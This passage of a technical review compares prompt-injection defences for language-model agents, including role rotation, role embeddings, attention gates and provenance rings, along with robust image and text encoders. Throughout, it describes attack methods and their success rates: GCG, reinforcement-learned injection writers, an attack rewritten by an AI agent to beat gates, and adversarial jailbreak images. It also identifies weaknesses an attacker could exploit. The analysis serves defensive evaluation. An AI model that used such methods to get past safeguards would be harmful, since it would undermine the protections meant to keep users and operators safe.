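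| Mistral 7B | 45.0% → 25.3% | 11.1% → 0.5% | 24.3% → 10.8% |

Every model improved on BIPIA-text. The improvement in the last column comes almost entirely from Qwen3 and Mistral, and the other four models together went only from 50.2% to 49.4%. Qwen3's starting figure is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 17 points over three training runs.

There is good evidence that the models use the rotation. In Llama 3.1 8B, Zverev and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With ASIDE, the classifier was perfect from the first layer and remained more accurate than with the other methods. With ISE, it was also perfect at first but fell to roughly the level of the delimiter model in later layers. They then ran the trained ASIDE model on data with planted probes, but gave the probe tokens ordinary instruction embeddings. The model obeyed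 nearly twice as many probes, although their wording was the same.

The angle matters too. On Qwen3 the separation score peaked at 90 degrees, with 71.4%, and fell for smaller and larger angles.

### Adding the label at every layer

ISE's label fades in later layers, which supports Kariyappa and Suh's reason for repeating it. Unlike ASIDE's models, theirs were trained on attack examples. They first trained each model to follow instructions, then trained it on planted instructions, using either supervised examples, as in StruQ, or preference pairs, as in SecAlign. This let them compare delimiters, ISE and AIR under the same training.

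Even the models without any defence resisted at least 96% of hand-written injections, so these injections could not distinguish the methods. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with GCG, which optimised 100 tokens against each model.

| Model | Training on attacks | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Supervised | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Preference pairs | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
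| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Preference pairs | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preference pairs | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

AIR had the lowest rate in every row. Kariyappa and Suh put the improvement over the next best method at 1.6 to 9.2 times, but in the last row it is only about 1.4 times. They also describe a steady progression from delimiters to ISE to AIR, but ISE did worse than delimiters on the smallest model. The loss of ordinary ability was small in most cases. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B with supervised training, which lost 4.2%.

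It is hard to tell how far this protection goes. Kariyappa and Suh used the same fixed phrase as the target of every planted instruction, a weakness that Jia and colleagues criticised in the tests of StruQ and SecAlign. They ran GCG for 50 steps against the supervised models and 200 against the others, which is short for this attack. More importantly, SecAlign also looked nearly immune to GCG before Pandya and colleagues targeted its attention mechanism. AIR's role vectors influence the attention scores but do not cap the weight of data tokens, so an attack on attention is the obvious next test. Kariyappa and Suh did not run one or compare AIR with ASIDE.

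### Why ASIDE models lost tool use

All these experiments used short, single requests. An assistant that uses tools has to call a program, read the output and decide what to do next, and nearly everything it reads is data.

In October 2026, Shilov and colleagues added ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They tried several kinds of training data and training methods and kept the version with the best balance of safety and ability. Without any attack, this version completed 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks. Under attack it completed 10.4%, compared with 53.6% for the original model. It completed none on AgentDyn, a similar benchmark with shopping, coding and household tasks. No attack succeeded on either benchmark, but this is weak evidence of security because the model completed so few tasks. Three of ASIDE's developers took part in the study, so unfamiliarity with the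 method probably doesn't explain the poor results. However, the study also proposes a competing defence, which gates attention by source.

Shilov and colleagues generally attribute defended models' loss of abilities to narrow training data, which consist of single requests with no tool calls or long conversations. They offer this explanation mainly for failures on prompts with several examples and on conversations with several turns. It fits ASIDE's results on prompts with several examples well. On a harder version of MMLU with five examples before each question, ASIDE scored 52.1% and the original model 68.3%. Everything in those prompts was trusted, so the model rotated none of the tokens, and the loss must come from changes that training made to the weights.

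A control experiment shows that narrow data alone do not explain the loss of tool use. The second and third rows below use the same data and the same small adapter, but only the third uses the rotation.

| GPT-OSS-20B version | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | Probes obeyed in the instruction | Probes obeyed in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 93.0% | 71.3% |
| Adapter, no rotation | 64.2% | 95.4% | 80.0% |
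| Adapter, rotation | 8.4% | 62.5% | 2.1% |
| Full fine-tuning, rotation (chosen version) | 9.5% | 89.6% | 8.7% |

Training on this narrow data left tool use intact without rotation, but tool use fell to between 5% and 11% in every rotated version.

Yet unreadable tool outputs cannot be the whole problem, because in 79 of the 95 tasks the chosen model never obtained one. In one of these tasks, it announced that it was fetching the user's to-do list and then stopped. At that point the prompt held only the system prompt and the user's request, neither of which was rotated, so the damage must be in the weights. A likely explanation is that the model had to change a great deal to cope with rotated input, and nothing in the training data kept its tool calls working as it changed. If so, both causes were necessary, and the remedy would be to train the rotated model on tool use, which Shilov and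 colleagues did not try. They also report no fully fine-tuned control without rotation, since their version without rotation used an adapter.

The chosen model also became worse at reading, and invented the contents of emails it was asked to summarise. It summarised a property developer's request for marketing videos as a taxpayer's request for advice on tax credits. Its separation results still look excellent, because it obeyed 89.6% of probes placed in the instruction and 8.7% of those placed in the data. However, a model can score low on probes in the data either because it declines to obey them or because it no longer understands the data.

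This casts some doubt on the original ASIDE results, but not much. The six smaller models' quality on general instructions changed by less than three points, but only about a quarter of those test requests include any data, so a moderate loss in the ability to read data would hardly show. Zverev and colleagues also began with plain pretrained models and did not test tool use.

### What the application has to know

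Like ASIDE, ISE and AIR depend on the application to label the source of each token correctly. The model does not check these labels, so if the application labels a planted instruction as part of the user's message, it carries the same authority as the user's own instructions.

Web pages are harder to label than emails. In a test with a browsing assistant, Shilov and colleagues marked a page's buttons and menus as trusted and everything visitors could write, including titles and links, as untrusted. Someone has to decide which parts of each site to trust. Some tasks also require the assistant to follow outside text, such as software installation steps. For these tasks, a label that means "do not obey" is wrong even though it identifies the source correctly.

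The model's own output also needs a label, and the methods label it differently. ISE gives it a separate role, and AIR gives it the lowest rank. The original ASIDE treats it as data, while the version chosen for GPT-OSS-20B treats it as trusted. Trusting it is risky because a model that copies a planted instruction into its reasoning or notes would then read the copy as trusted text.

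## Attention gates that depend on a token's source

When a token's vector includes a role label, each attention head can still give most of its weight to a data token. Two defences from autumn 2026 put the label into the attention formula, so a token's source directly changes how much weight the token gets.

### How the gates work

Prompt injections seem to act through particular attention heads. *Attention Tracker*, by Hung, Ko and colleagues, identified heads whose attention shifts from the user's instruction to the planted one, and used this shift to detect attacks. Heads of Security, the October 2026 defence by Shilov and colleagues, builds on such findings. If only some heads carry a planted instruction into the answer, training could restrict those heads and leave the others able to process the document.

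The application sorts all tokens into three groups. The system prompt, the user's message and the model's own output are trusted, and tool outputs are untrusted. The third group, template tokens, contains the markers that structure a chat, such as role headers. Each head has a table of nine learned numbers g, one for each combination of the attending token's group and the attended token's group. If sⱼ is the usual score of token j, the head computes its weights from

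softmax(sⱼ + log σ(g))

where g is the table entry for that pair of groups and σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) lies between 0 and 1. The softmax exponentiates each score before it normalises, and

exp(sⱼ + log σ(g)) = exp(sⱼ) · exp(log σ(g)) = σ(g) · exp(sⱼ)

Adding log σ(g) to the score multiplies the token's unnormalised attention weight by σ(g). A gate value near 1 barely changes that weight, and a value near 0 reduces it almost to zero.

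The toy example from the start of the report shows the effect. After the attack, the scores were 2 for "Translate", 4 for the attacker's token and 1 for the colon. Their exponentials are 7.39, 54.60 and 2.72, so the attacker's token had a weight of 0.844. If the gate is 1 for trusted tokens and 0.1 for untrusted ones, the attacker's 54.60 becomes 5.46, and the weights become 0.475 for "Translate", 0.351 for the attacker's token and 0.175 for the colon. "Translate" again has the largest weight, and the output moves from (−0.73, 0.04) to (0.12, 0.17).

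However, the gate does not cap the attention weight of the attacker's token. A gate of 0.1 lowers the token's score by 2.3, so an attacker who found a token with a score of 6.3 instead of 4 would restore the weight to 0.844. In a real model, the attacker may not be able to raise the score that far in every head that matters.

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so the defence trains 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 parameters, compared with the 349 million in SecAlign's adapter. The original weights stay frozen, and training uses the same kind of preference pairs as SecAlign.

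If every token in the input has the same gate, the gate cancels:

σ(g) · exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ σ(g) · exp(sⱼ) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

An input whose tokens are all trusted therefore gets the same attention weights as in the original model, though only approximately in practice, because real prompts also contain template tokens, which have their own gates. In GPT-OSS-20B, each head also has a "sink", an extra learned score that absorbs attention and contributes nothing to the output. The sink needs a gate too, which brings the total for that model to 24 × 64 × 12 = 18,432 gates.

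The measured differences on trusted prompts are small. With five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 82.3% on the MMLU exam questions without gates and 80.0% with them, and Llama scored 82.8% and 82.4%. The gates also avoided a problem that SecAlign has in conversations. Shilov and colleagues gave Llama three unrelated tasks in a row, one of which came with untrusted data. The original and gated models completed nearly all of them, but when the data came in the second turn, Meta SecAlign completed only 43% of the tasks in that turn. In one conversation, it returned to an earlier Thai recipe when asked about something else. SecAlign and the gates learned from the same kind of data, so Shilov and colleagues attribute the difference to how little the gates can change. The gates can redirect attention but can't teach the model a new habit, such as obeying the first instruction it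 sees.

The gates' effect depends on which heads they restrain. Shilov and colleagues tried a single untrained gate for all heads, which cut the relative weight of untrusted tokens to about a tenth. With this gate, the model completed 50.8% of its tasks on AgentDojo under attack, and 1.5% of attacks succeeded. The learned gates did better on both measures, with 59.6% and 1.1%. The comparison slightly favours the learned gates, because the single gate also weakened attention between tokens within a tool output, which may have made the output harder to understand.

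### An attacker that learns from success

Shilov and colleagues tested the gates against a black-box attacker using RL-Hammer, which Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) developed in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. RL-Hammer uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections, based only on whether its attempts succeed. An attacker trained on the smaller version of Meta SecAlign succeeded 98% of the time against that version and 99% against the 70B version, which its developers had thought nearly immune.

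Shilov and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each defended model and tested it on 100 new cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants instructions in the tool outputs an assistant reads. An attack succeeded if the assistant's first tool call was to the attacker's tool. They also trained one attacker on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The table gives success rates against GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before answering.

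| Attacker trained on | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no defence | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with gates | 89% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% |

The most successful attacker had a success rate of 97% without a defence, 85% against SecAlign and 10% against the gates. On Llama, the highest rates were 99%, 82% and 1% respectively. Fixed injections had not succeeded in any of the GPT-OSS cases, even without a defence.

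The attacker trained on the gated model did worse against the gates than the one trained on SecAlign, even though it had practised against them. This is probably because it hardly ever succeeded in training. RL-Hammer compares several attempts at the same goal and shifts the attacking model towards the better ones, so the model learns little when every attempt fails.

During training, 80.2% of the attacker's attempts against SecAlign succeeded, compared with 3.2% of those against the gates. The attacker made eight attempts per goal. If attempts were independent at those rates, about 77% of the groups of eight against the gates would contain no success, while almost every group against SecAlign would contain several. On Llama, the attacker never succeeded against the gates in training. RL-Hammer also gives partial credit for success against an easier model, but that mostly teaches the attacker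 to defeat the easier model, which it did in 98% to 100% of attempts.

Results at low reasoning effort support this explanation. The attacker trained against the gates succeeded in 40% of its training attempts and 36% of the time in the test, which was more than any attacker trained on another model and the worst measured result for the gates. Training against the gates therefore does help once the attacker gets enough feedback, and the maximum of 10% holds only at medium effort. The gates still did clearly better than SecAlign, whose worst result at low effort was 82%.

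A failed training run is weak evidence of how a better-trained attacker would do. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that when a defence blocks nearly everything, the attacking model fixates on the few injections that happened to work, its output loses variety and it stops exploring. Their training method keeps the output varied and gives rare successes more weight. It outperformed RL-Hammer and six other attacks across 13 benchmarks. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramer identified a similar problem and replaced the plain success signal with one that compares candidates, so the attacker can learn from failed attempts.

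RL-Hammer is also not the strongest attack in other comparisons. *AutoDojo* (2026) gave RL-Hammer and PISmith their full published training budgets, and both improved against nearly every defence, but AutoDojo's own attack was still the strongest against eight defences. *PIPETTE* (November 2026) still counts RL-Hammer and PISmith as the state of the art among attacks trained by reinforcement learning, so RL-Hammer was a reasonable choice. But Shilov and colleagues did not run PISmith, which was designed for the situation in which RL-Hammer failed.

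### An attack rewritten to defeat the gates

A white-box attacker doesn't have this problem, because the model's gradients show which changes bring an attack closer to success even when every attempt so far has failed. Shilov and colleagues began with an attack from *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI coding agents write and improve attack algorithms. The agents get more than 30 earlier methods and a fixed computing budget, test each new version, and build on the results. Their best algorithm succeeded in every case tested on Meta SecAlign 70B, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. *Claudini*, which Shilov co-wrote, argues that any new defence should at least be tested against this kind of search.

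GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 versions of the attack against the gates. It could read the model's weights, the gate values and all earlier results, and it tested each version on six cases from AgentDojo. Shilov and colleagues selected the version that succeeded on three of the six and ran it on 200 separate cases, half from AgentDojo and half from InjecAgent. The attack optimised a new string of 120 tokens for each case and computed its gradients through the gates.

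The next table gives the number of floating-point operations per case at which half of the attacks had succeeded.

| Benchmark | No defence or SecAlign | Gates | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2 to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 to 2.7 times |
| InjecAgent | 0.85 to 0.95 × 10¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ | 3.2 to 3.6 times |

The gates therefore made the attack need about three times as much computation but did not stop it. At the full budget of 10¹⁷ operations, the attack had broken 90% of the InjecAgent cases with gates, 95% without a defence and 100% with SecAlign. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about ten minutes for the gated model's 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with just under four minutes for the undefended model. The extra time wouldn't deter an attacker who had the model's weights and knew the prompt.

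With the same budget, the unmodified Claudini attack broke only 2% of the InjecAgent cases with gates, compared with 90% for the rewritten attack. Some of this difference has nothing to do with the gates, since the rewrite also raised success against the undefended model from 31% to 95%. Still, a developer who tested only the published attack would have concluded that the gates were almost unbreakable on that benchmark.

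On Llama, the gates showed no advantage over SecAlign. The model is much larger, so Shilov and colleagues raised the budget fiftyfold and could run only 20 cases. The attack succeeded on 12 without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates. The sample is too small to rank the two defences, so the only evidence that gates are harder to break by white-box attack than SecAlign comes from GPT-OSS-20B.

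### What the gates cost

The gates lowered the success rate of fixed attacks on ordinary agent benchmarks to about 1%, but their effect on useful work varied widely. In the table, WASP is the browsing-assistant test from the previous section, and the GPT-OSS figures are for the most strongly trained gates, which Shilov and colleagues use for their main results.

| Model and benchmark | Tasks completed without attack, original → gates | Attack success, original → gates |
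|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 53.7% → 58.5% | 23.1% → 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDyn | 33.7% → 18.3% | 18.5% → 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WASP | 66.5% → 62.2% | 7.6% → 1.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AgentDyn | 58.3% → 41.7% | 38.2% → 0.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, WASP | 56.2% → 41.6% | 10.2% → 0.2% |

Gating cut the number of AgentDyn tasks that the Llama model completed by almost half. SecAlign completed more tasks than the gated model (41.7%), but also had a higher attack success rate (5.4%). On GPT-OSS, a more weakly trained set of gates completed 55.0% of the AgentDyn tasks but let 8.9% of attacks through, so the developer has to choose between completing more tasks and blocking more attacks.

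Shilov and colleagues do not explain the drop on AgentDyn, but their test with a single gate suggests a possible reason. With that gate at its strongest setting, GPT-OSS still completed 22.6% of its tasks on AgentDojo under attack, but only 2.7% on AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks seem to depend more on close attention to tool outputs, so any defence that reduces this attention would reduce task completion more there.

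Users of the gated model are safer, but they are less likely to learn that somebody tried to attack them. In one test, the models had to summarise emails and flag any planted instructions. The original GPT-OSS model flagged 11.0% of these instructions, and the gated model flagged 3.1%.

To find the reason, Shilov and colleagues looked at how the gates had changed each head. For a trusted token that attends to earlier text, they computed

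Δ = log σ(g for trusted text) − log σ(g for untrusted text)

Δ is 2.3 with gates of 1 and 0.1, and −2.3 with the gates swapped. Most heads had a positive Δ, so training had reduced their attention to untrusted text. A minority had a negative Δ and attended to untrusted text more than before. Shilov and colleagues suspected that these heads help to recognise injections, and switched off the gates on one group of heads at a time.

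| Active gates in GPT-OSS-20B | Sends the attacker's email | Flags the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.0% |
| Only on heads turned away from untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.6% |
| Only on heads turned towards untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.2% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.1% |

The gates that turn attention heads towards untrusted text more than doubled the flagging rate when they acted alone. The other gates lowered it to about a third, and their effect outweighs the increase when all gates are active. This makes sense, because a model that pays less attention to a planted instruction is less likely to flag it.

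The gates that help with flagging also lowered the rate of emails sent, but this is weak evidence for keeping only those gates. The original model sent the attacker's email less than 1% of the time, which leaves little room to compare the versions. Nobody has tested this subset of gates against an attacker that adapts.

Gating also requires a model that computes a separate score for each pair of tokens. Some newer designs, known as linear attention, do not compute these scores, so they would need a different mechanism.

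### Provenance-Aware Transformers

In September 2026, a month before Heads of Security, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, described a related design called Provenance-Aware Transformers. It sorts tokens into four levels, or rings:

- ring 0: the system prompt
- ring 1: the model's own output
- ring 2: the user's message and other permitted content
- ring 3: untrusted external text

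The design marks the ring in two places. At the input, it adds a learned vector for the ring to the token's embedding, much as ISE does:

e(x) + α · o_r

Here o_r is the vector for ring r, and α is a single learned number that starts at 0.1. The model normalises the sum immediately afterwards, so the ring vector's share shrinks if the ordinary embeddings grow during training. Training can counteract this by raising α.

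In every attention layer, the design then adds a bias to the score of each pair of tokens:

q·k/√d + B(r, r′)

where r is the ring of the attending token and r′ that of the token it attends to. A bias of B multiplies the unnormalised weight by exp(B), so this is the same operation as a gate, with B in place of log σ(g). The difference is that all heads and layers share one table of 16 numbers.

The table starts at zero except for the two entries that apply when the model's own output or the user's message attends to untrusted text. These start at −δ, where δ is a large constant. The entry for the user's message is meant to stop a later part of that message from picking up information from the untrusted text and passing it to the answer. Zhang and colleagues do not give the value of δ. At δ = 10, a token's unnormalised weight would shrink by a factor of about 22,000, which for most purposes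 would delete the token.

Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples, including conversations, exam questions, mathematics and code, so that the model gets used to the new components. Two extra terms in the loss shape the ring vectors:

cos²(o₀, o₂) and max(‖o₂‖ − ‖o₀‖ + m, 0)

The first is smallest when the vectors for the system prompt and the user are perpendicular. The second makes the system prompt's vector longer than the user's by at least a margin m. The second stage uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain a planted instruction. The correct answer is always the one a model would give without the planted instruction.

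Zhang and colleagues tested four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The next table shows attack success on Llama 3 8B for three sets of fixed injections. SEP resembles the training data, while the other two differ from it in tasks and injection style. For ordinary requests, the last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers over the original model's, after correcting for length. A value of 50% means equal quality.

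| Version | SEP | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.5% | 24.1% | 17.2% | – |
| Fine-tuned without rings | 0.8% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 58.1% |
| Full design | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| Without the first training stage | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| Bias set to zero after training | 72.0% | 89.7% | 67.6% | not reported |

The first stage thus preserves the quality of ordinary answers and has no effect on attack success. Without the bias, the model obeys injections far more often than the original model did. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the bias is the main mechanism, and it plainly is in the trained model. But the ablation exaggerates how much the bias adds, because the bias hid the planted text during training and the other weights never had to learn to ignore it. The model without rings is a fairer comparison,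 because it learned to resist injections by other means. The full design improves on that model by almost nothing on SEP and by 8.6 points on DataSentinel. The largest gain was on Mistral 7B, where attack success on another unfamiliar set fell from 17.8% to 0.03%.

The results do not establish whether the model can still use text in ring 3. In the second training stage, Zhang and colleagues inserted each instruction into a longer passage, putting the instruction in ring 3 and the surrounding text in ring 2. A real application would have to put an entire email in ring 3 because it would not have a label showing which sentence is the attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design then suppresses the legitimate content along with the injection.

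They tested usefulness only on ordinary requests without untrusted text. An assistant that could not read emails would do equally well on that test and would also resist every injection in an email. Heads of Security faced a harder test because the agent benchmarks required it to complete tasks using entirely untrusted tool outputs. Its poor results with a single gate for all heads suggest that one shared table would make such tasks difficult, although a model retrained with the table might adapt.

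Zhang and colleagues also report that, on three models, their design stopped every jailbreak from a public collection. But they placed the jailbreaks in ring 3, as if an outsider had written them. The result shows that the bias suppresses harmful requests, as well as other instructions, in external text. It is not evidence that the design stops ordinary jailbreaks, which the user types and are therefore in ring 2.

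### How closely the attacks fitted each defence

Provenance-Aware Transformers reported far better results against white-box attacks than Heads of Security, which the rewritten Claudini attack broke in up to 90% of cases. Zhang and colleagues ran two attacks, GCG and Neural Exec, against Llama 3 8B. GCG's success rate fell from 50.7% on the original model to 1.4%, and Neural Exec's fell from 48.4% to 1.6%. (The paper's text gives 47.8% and 0.9% for Neural Exec.)

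These figures say more about the attacks than about the defences.

| | Heads of Security | Provenance-Aware Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacker trained on the defended model | RL-Hammer | none |
| White-box attack | rewritten 50 times against the defence | two published attacks |
| Optimised text | a new string for each case | one string for many cases |
| Limit | 10¹⁷ operations per case on GPT-OSS-20B | 2,000 steps |
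| Highest white-box success | 90% | 1.6% |

Zhang and colleagues optimised both attacks on the defended model, so the tests were not static. But neither attack was designed to account for the rings, and a single string that works in many prompts is harder to find than a new one for each prompt.

Their control suggests that GCG was weak in this test. GCG succeeded only 3.2% of the time against the version without rings, which has only ordinary fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues' GCG attacks scored at least 0.80 out of 1 against StruQ, which also relies on fine-tuning, on the same base model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and training data, but fine-tuning alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. Neural Exec is better evidence, because it succeeded 19.7% of the time against the version without rings and 1.6% against the full design.

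Zhang and colleagues correctly argue that an attacker cannot change a token's ring by changing its wording, which rules out fake delimiters and similar tricks. But the ring only lowers the score by a fixed amount, and the attacker still chooses the tokens that determine the rest of it. A very large δ may outweigh any realistic choice of tokens, which would give real protection but leave the model unable to read the text. If δ is small enough for the model to read the text, an attacker can try to raise the score.

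Shilov and colleagues came closer to a worst-case test because they adapted their attack to the defence. However, the attack was designed to make the attacker's tool call more likely, not to raise attention to the planted text in the gated heads. Pandya and colleagues showed against SecAlign that an attack on the attention weights can succeed where one that ignores the model's structure fails. Neither gating paper tried such an attack, although both defences work by changing those weights.

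## Whether protection carries over between images and text

The gates and role labels were built for text, and most of the CLIP defences were built for images. A large vision-language model accepts both kinds of input, so an attacker can use whichever is less protected.

### Why pixels are easier to attack than words

In a model like LLaVA, every operation between the pixels and the answer has a gradient. An attacker can therefore compute in one backward pass how to change all 150,528 colour values at once, and can nearly always take a small step in that direction. Small steps are not possible in text because each token must be replaced with another from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose a word's embedding were the single number 0.2 and the gradient pointed towards a slightly higher value. If the nearest words were at −0.5 and 0.9, the attacker would have to jump to 0.9, where the gradient computed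 at 0.2 may be useless. Attacks such as GCG therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then run the model on hundreds of candidates.

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) compared image and text attacks on Chameleon-7B, which converts images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Successful jailbreaks of both kinds took about 100 steps. The researchers estimated that the text attack, GCG, needed 2.6 times as much computation, although it optimised only 20 tokens and the image attack optimised 1,024. The image attack succeeded on 71.3% of harmful requests and GCG on 63.8%.

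However, the image result comes from a modified Chameleon. Converting an image into tokens leaves no usable gradient, so Rando and colleagues replaced the conversion with a smooth approximation, which they also used when measuring success. With the real conversion restored, the same attack succeeded on 47.5% of requests, a lower rate than GCG's. Converting images into discrete tokens therefore removes some of the advantage of attacking through pixels, at least until someone finds a better approximation.

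### Protecting one encoder of CLIP

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) attacked CLIP's image inputs, its class descriptions, and both together. The image attack used 100 PGD steps at ε = 1/255. The text attack replaced one word of the description, usually the class name. Their defence, MMCoA, fine-tunes CLIP with one loss that matches attacked images to clean text and another that matches attacked text to clean images. Training with only one of these losses gives a defence for only one kind of input. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

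| Training | No attack | Image attack | Text attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Attacked images only | 53.5% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| Attacked text only | 51.5% | 3.1% | 50.8% | 8.0% |
| Both | 67.8% | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

Hardly any protection carried over between images and text. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, training on attacked images raised accuracy under the text attack from 79.7% to 86.8%. But fine-tuning on clean data alone raised it to 96.2%, so the gain from training on attacked images probably came from adapting to the dataset.

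Undefended CLIP kept 1.8% accuracy under the combined attack but only 0.8% under the image attack alone, so the combined attack is not a worst case. The text attack can change what a sentence means by replacing a class name, so a model that then gives a different answer has not necessarily made a mistake.

Joint training also lost most of its lead on unfamiliar data. When Zhou and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested under the combined attack, MMCoA averaged 22.0% across 15 datasets, and TeCoA, which trains on attacked images only, averaged 20.0%. They found no method that gave significant protection against text attacks on unfamiliar data.

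A 2025 study kept closer to the original meaning by changing single characters. In LEAF, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, train the text encoder f to minimise

‖f(s′) − f₀(s)‖²

where f₀ is the original encoder, s a sentence and s′ a damaging version with one character changed. To find s′, the training program tries a blank at 50 random positions, picks the most harmful position and tries 50 random characters there. It rejects changes that create a new English word, since an encoder should not learn to treat "cat" and "car" alike. Without that rule, clean accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 74.7% to 65.5%, even though the image encoder had not changed.

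They then tried every combination of ordinary and robust encoders. The image attacks had a perturbation limit of 2/255, and the text attacks changed one character in a news item that CLIP was classifying by topic.

| Robust encoder | Images, clean | Images, attacked | News, clean | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
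| Text | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Protection did not carry over here, which is unsurprising because CLIP's encoders are separate networks whose outputs are combined only in the final comparison. The attention-guided training for multimodal attacks, described earlier, also has to include both image attacks and text attacks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test attacks optimised on both inputs together, so the last row does not show that two robust encoders withstand a joint attack.

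A robust text encoder matters more where outsiders supply the text, as in image search, than in ordinary classification, where only the developer can change the class names. Changing two characters in each query lowered the share of searches that put the right picture first from 49.1% to 30.7% for ordinary CLIP, and from 48.7% to 40.2% for CLIP with robust image and text encoders.

### A robust image encoder inside LLaVA

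FARE, the robust encoder of Schlarmann and colleagues, trains on the loss

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²

where f is now the image encoder in training and f₀ the original. The unaltered image is one of the permitted values of z, so the loss also holds clean features in place, which is why LLaVA needed no retraining. Training takes two passes over ImageNet without labels, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

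TeCoA, the older robust encoder, is trained using cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. LLaVA's language model receives the vectors with their lengths intact, so a change in length that doesn't affect classification can still worsen its output. On clean images, LLaVA's average score over two captioning and two question-answering tasks was 76.2 with ordinary CLIP, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA, with both robust encoders trained against perturbations of up to 4/255.

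FARE works best against an attacker who wants one particular sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 steps per attack. Every attempt succeeded against ordinary LLaVA, and none succeeded against FARE at either 2/255 or 4/255. Attacks that aim for any wrong answer still do a lot of damage, cutting FARE's average from 65.0 to 26.3 at 4/255, though ordinary CLIP fell to 1.0. FARE also made LLaVA worse at judging whether an object is in a picture, lowering its F1 score from 84.5 to 76.3.

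Its results on jailbreak images show what an image encoder can and cannot do. The table counts harmful answers to 40 requests.

| Budget for the image | Ordinary CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

For image perturbations up to 32/255, FARE prevented most of the additional harmful responses caused by the attack. It did not prevent LLaVA from answering the 12 or 13 requests it already answered without an attack, because FARE leaves the language model unchanged. A text jailbreak should get through for the same reason. An instruction written legibly in the picture should also get through, since FARE's training preserves the features of the clean image, including any readable text. Schlarmann and colleagues call the jailbreak test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

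### Newer encoders

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tests FARE and several newer encoders at 8/255, twice the budget FARE was trained for. The strongest attack runs APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, against several correct answers, then attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. CIDEr scores measure how closely the captions agree with captions written by people, and can exceed 100.

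| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on attacked ImageNet images | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA also trained on attacks | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

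Sim-CLIP, like FARE, fine-tunes CLIP and keeps its features close to the original. AdPO trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean images and reject the outputs that attacked images produce. It improved on FARE but was similarly weak under the strongest attack. AdvXLCLIP-L is as large as CLIP's encoder but was trained on attacked images throughout, using web-scale image-text pairs. Its features need not stay close to CLIP's, so Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA to work with it.

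The improvement is large and extends to attacks that try to force a chosen caption. At a perturbation size of 8/255, those attacks largely succeeded again against FARE, while LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L mostly resisted them. Malik and colleagues also report fewer toxic answers to jailbreak images, without training on jailbreaks.

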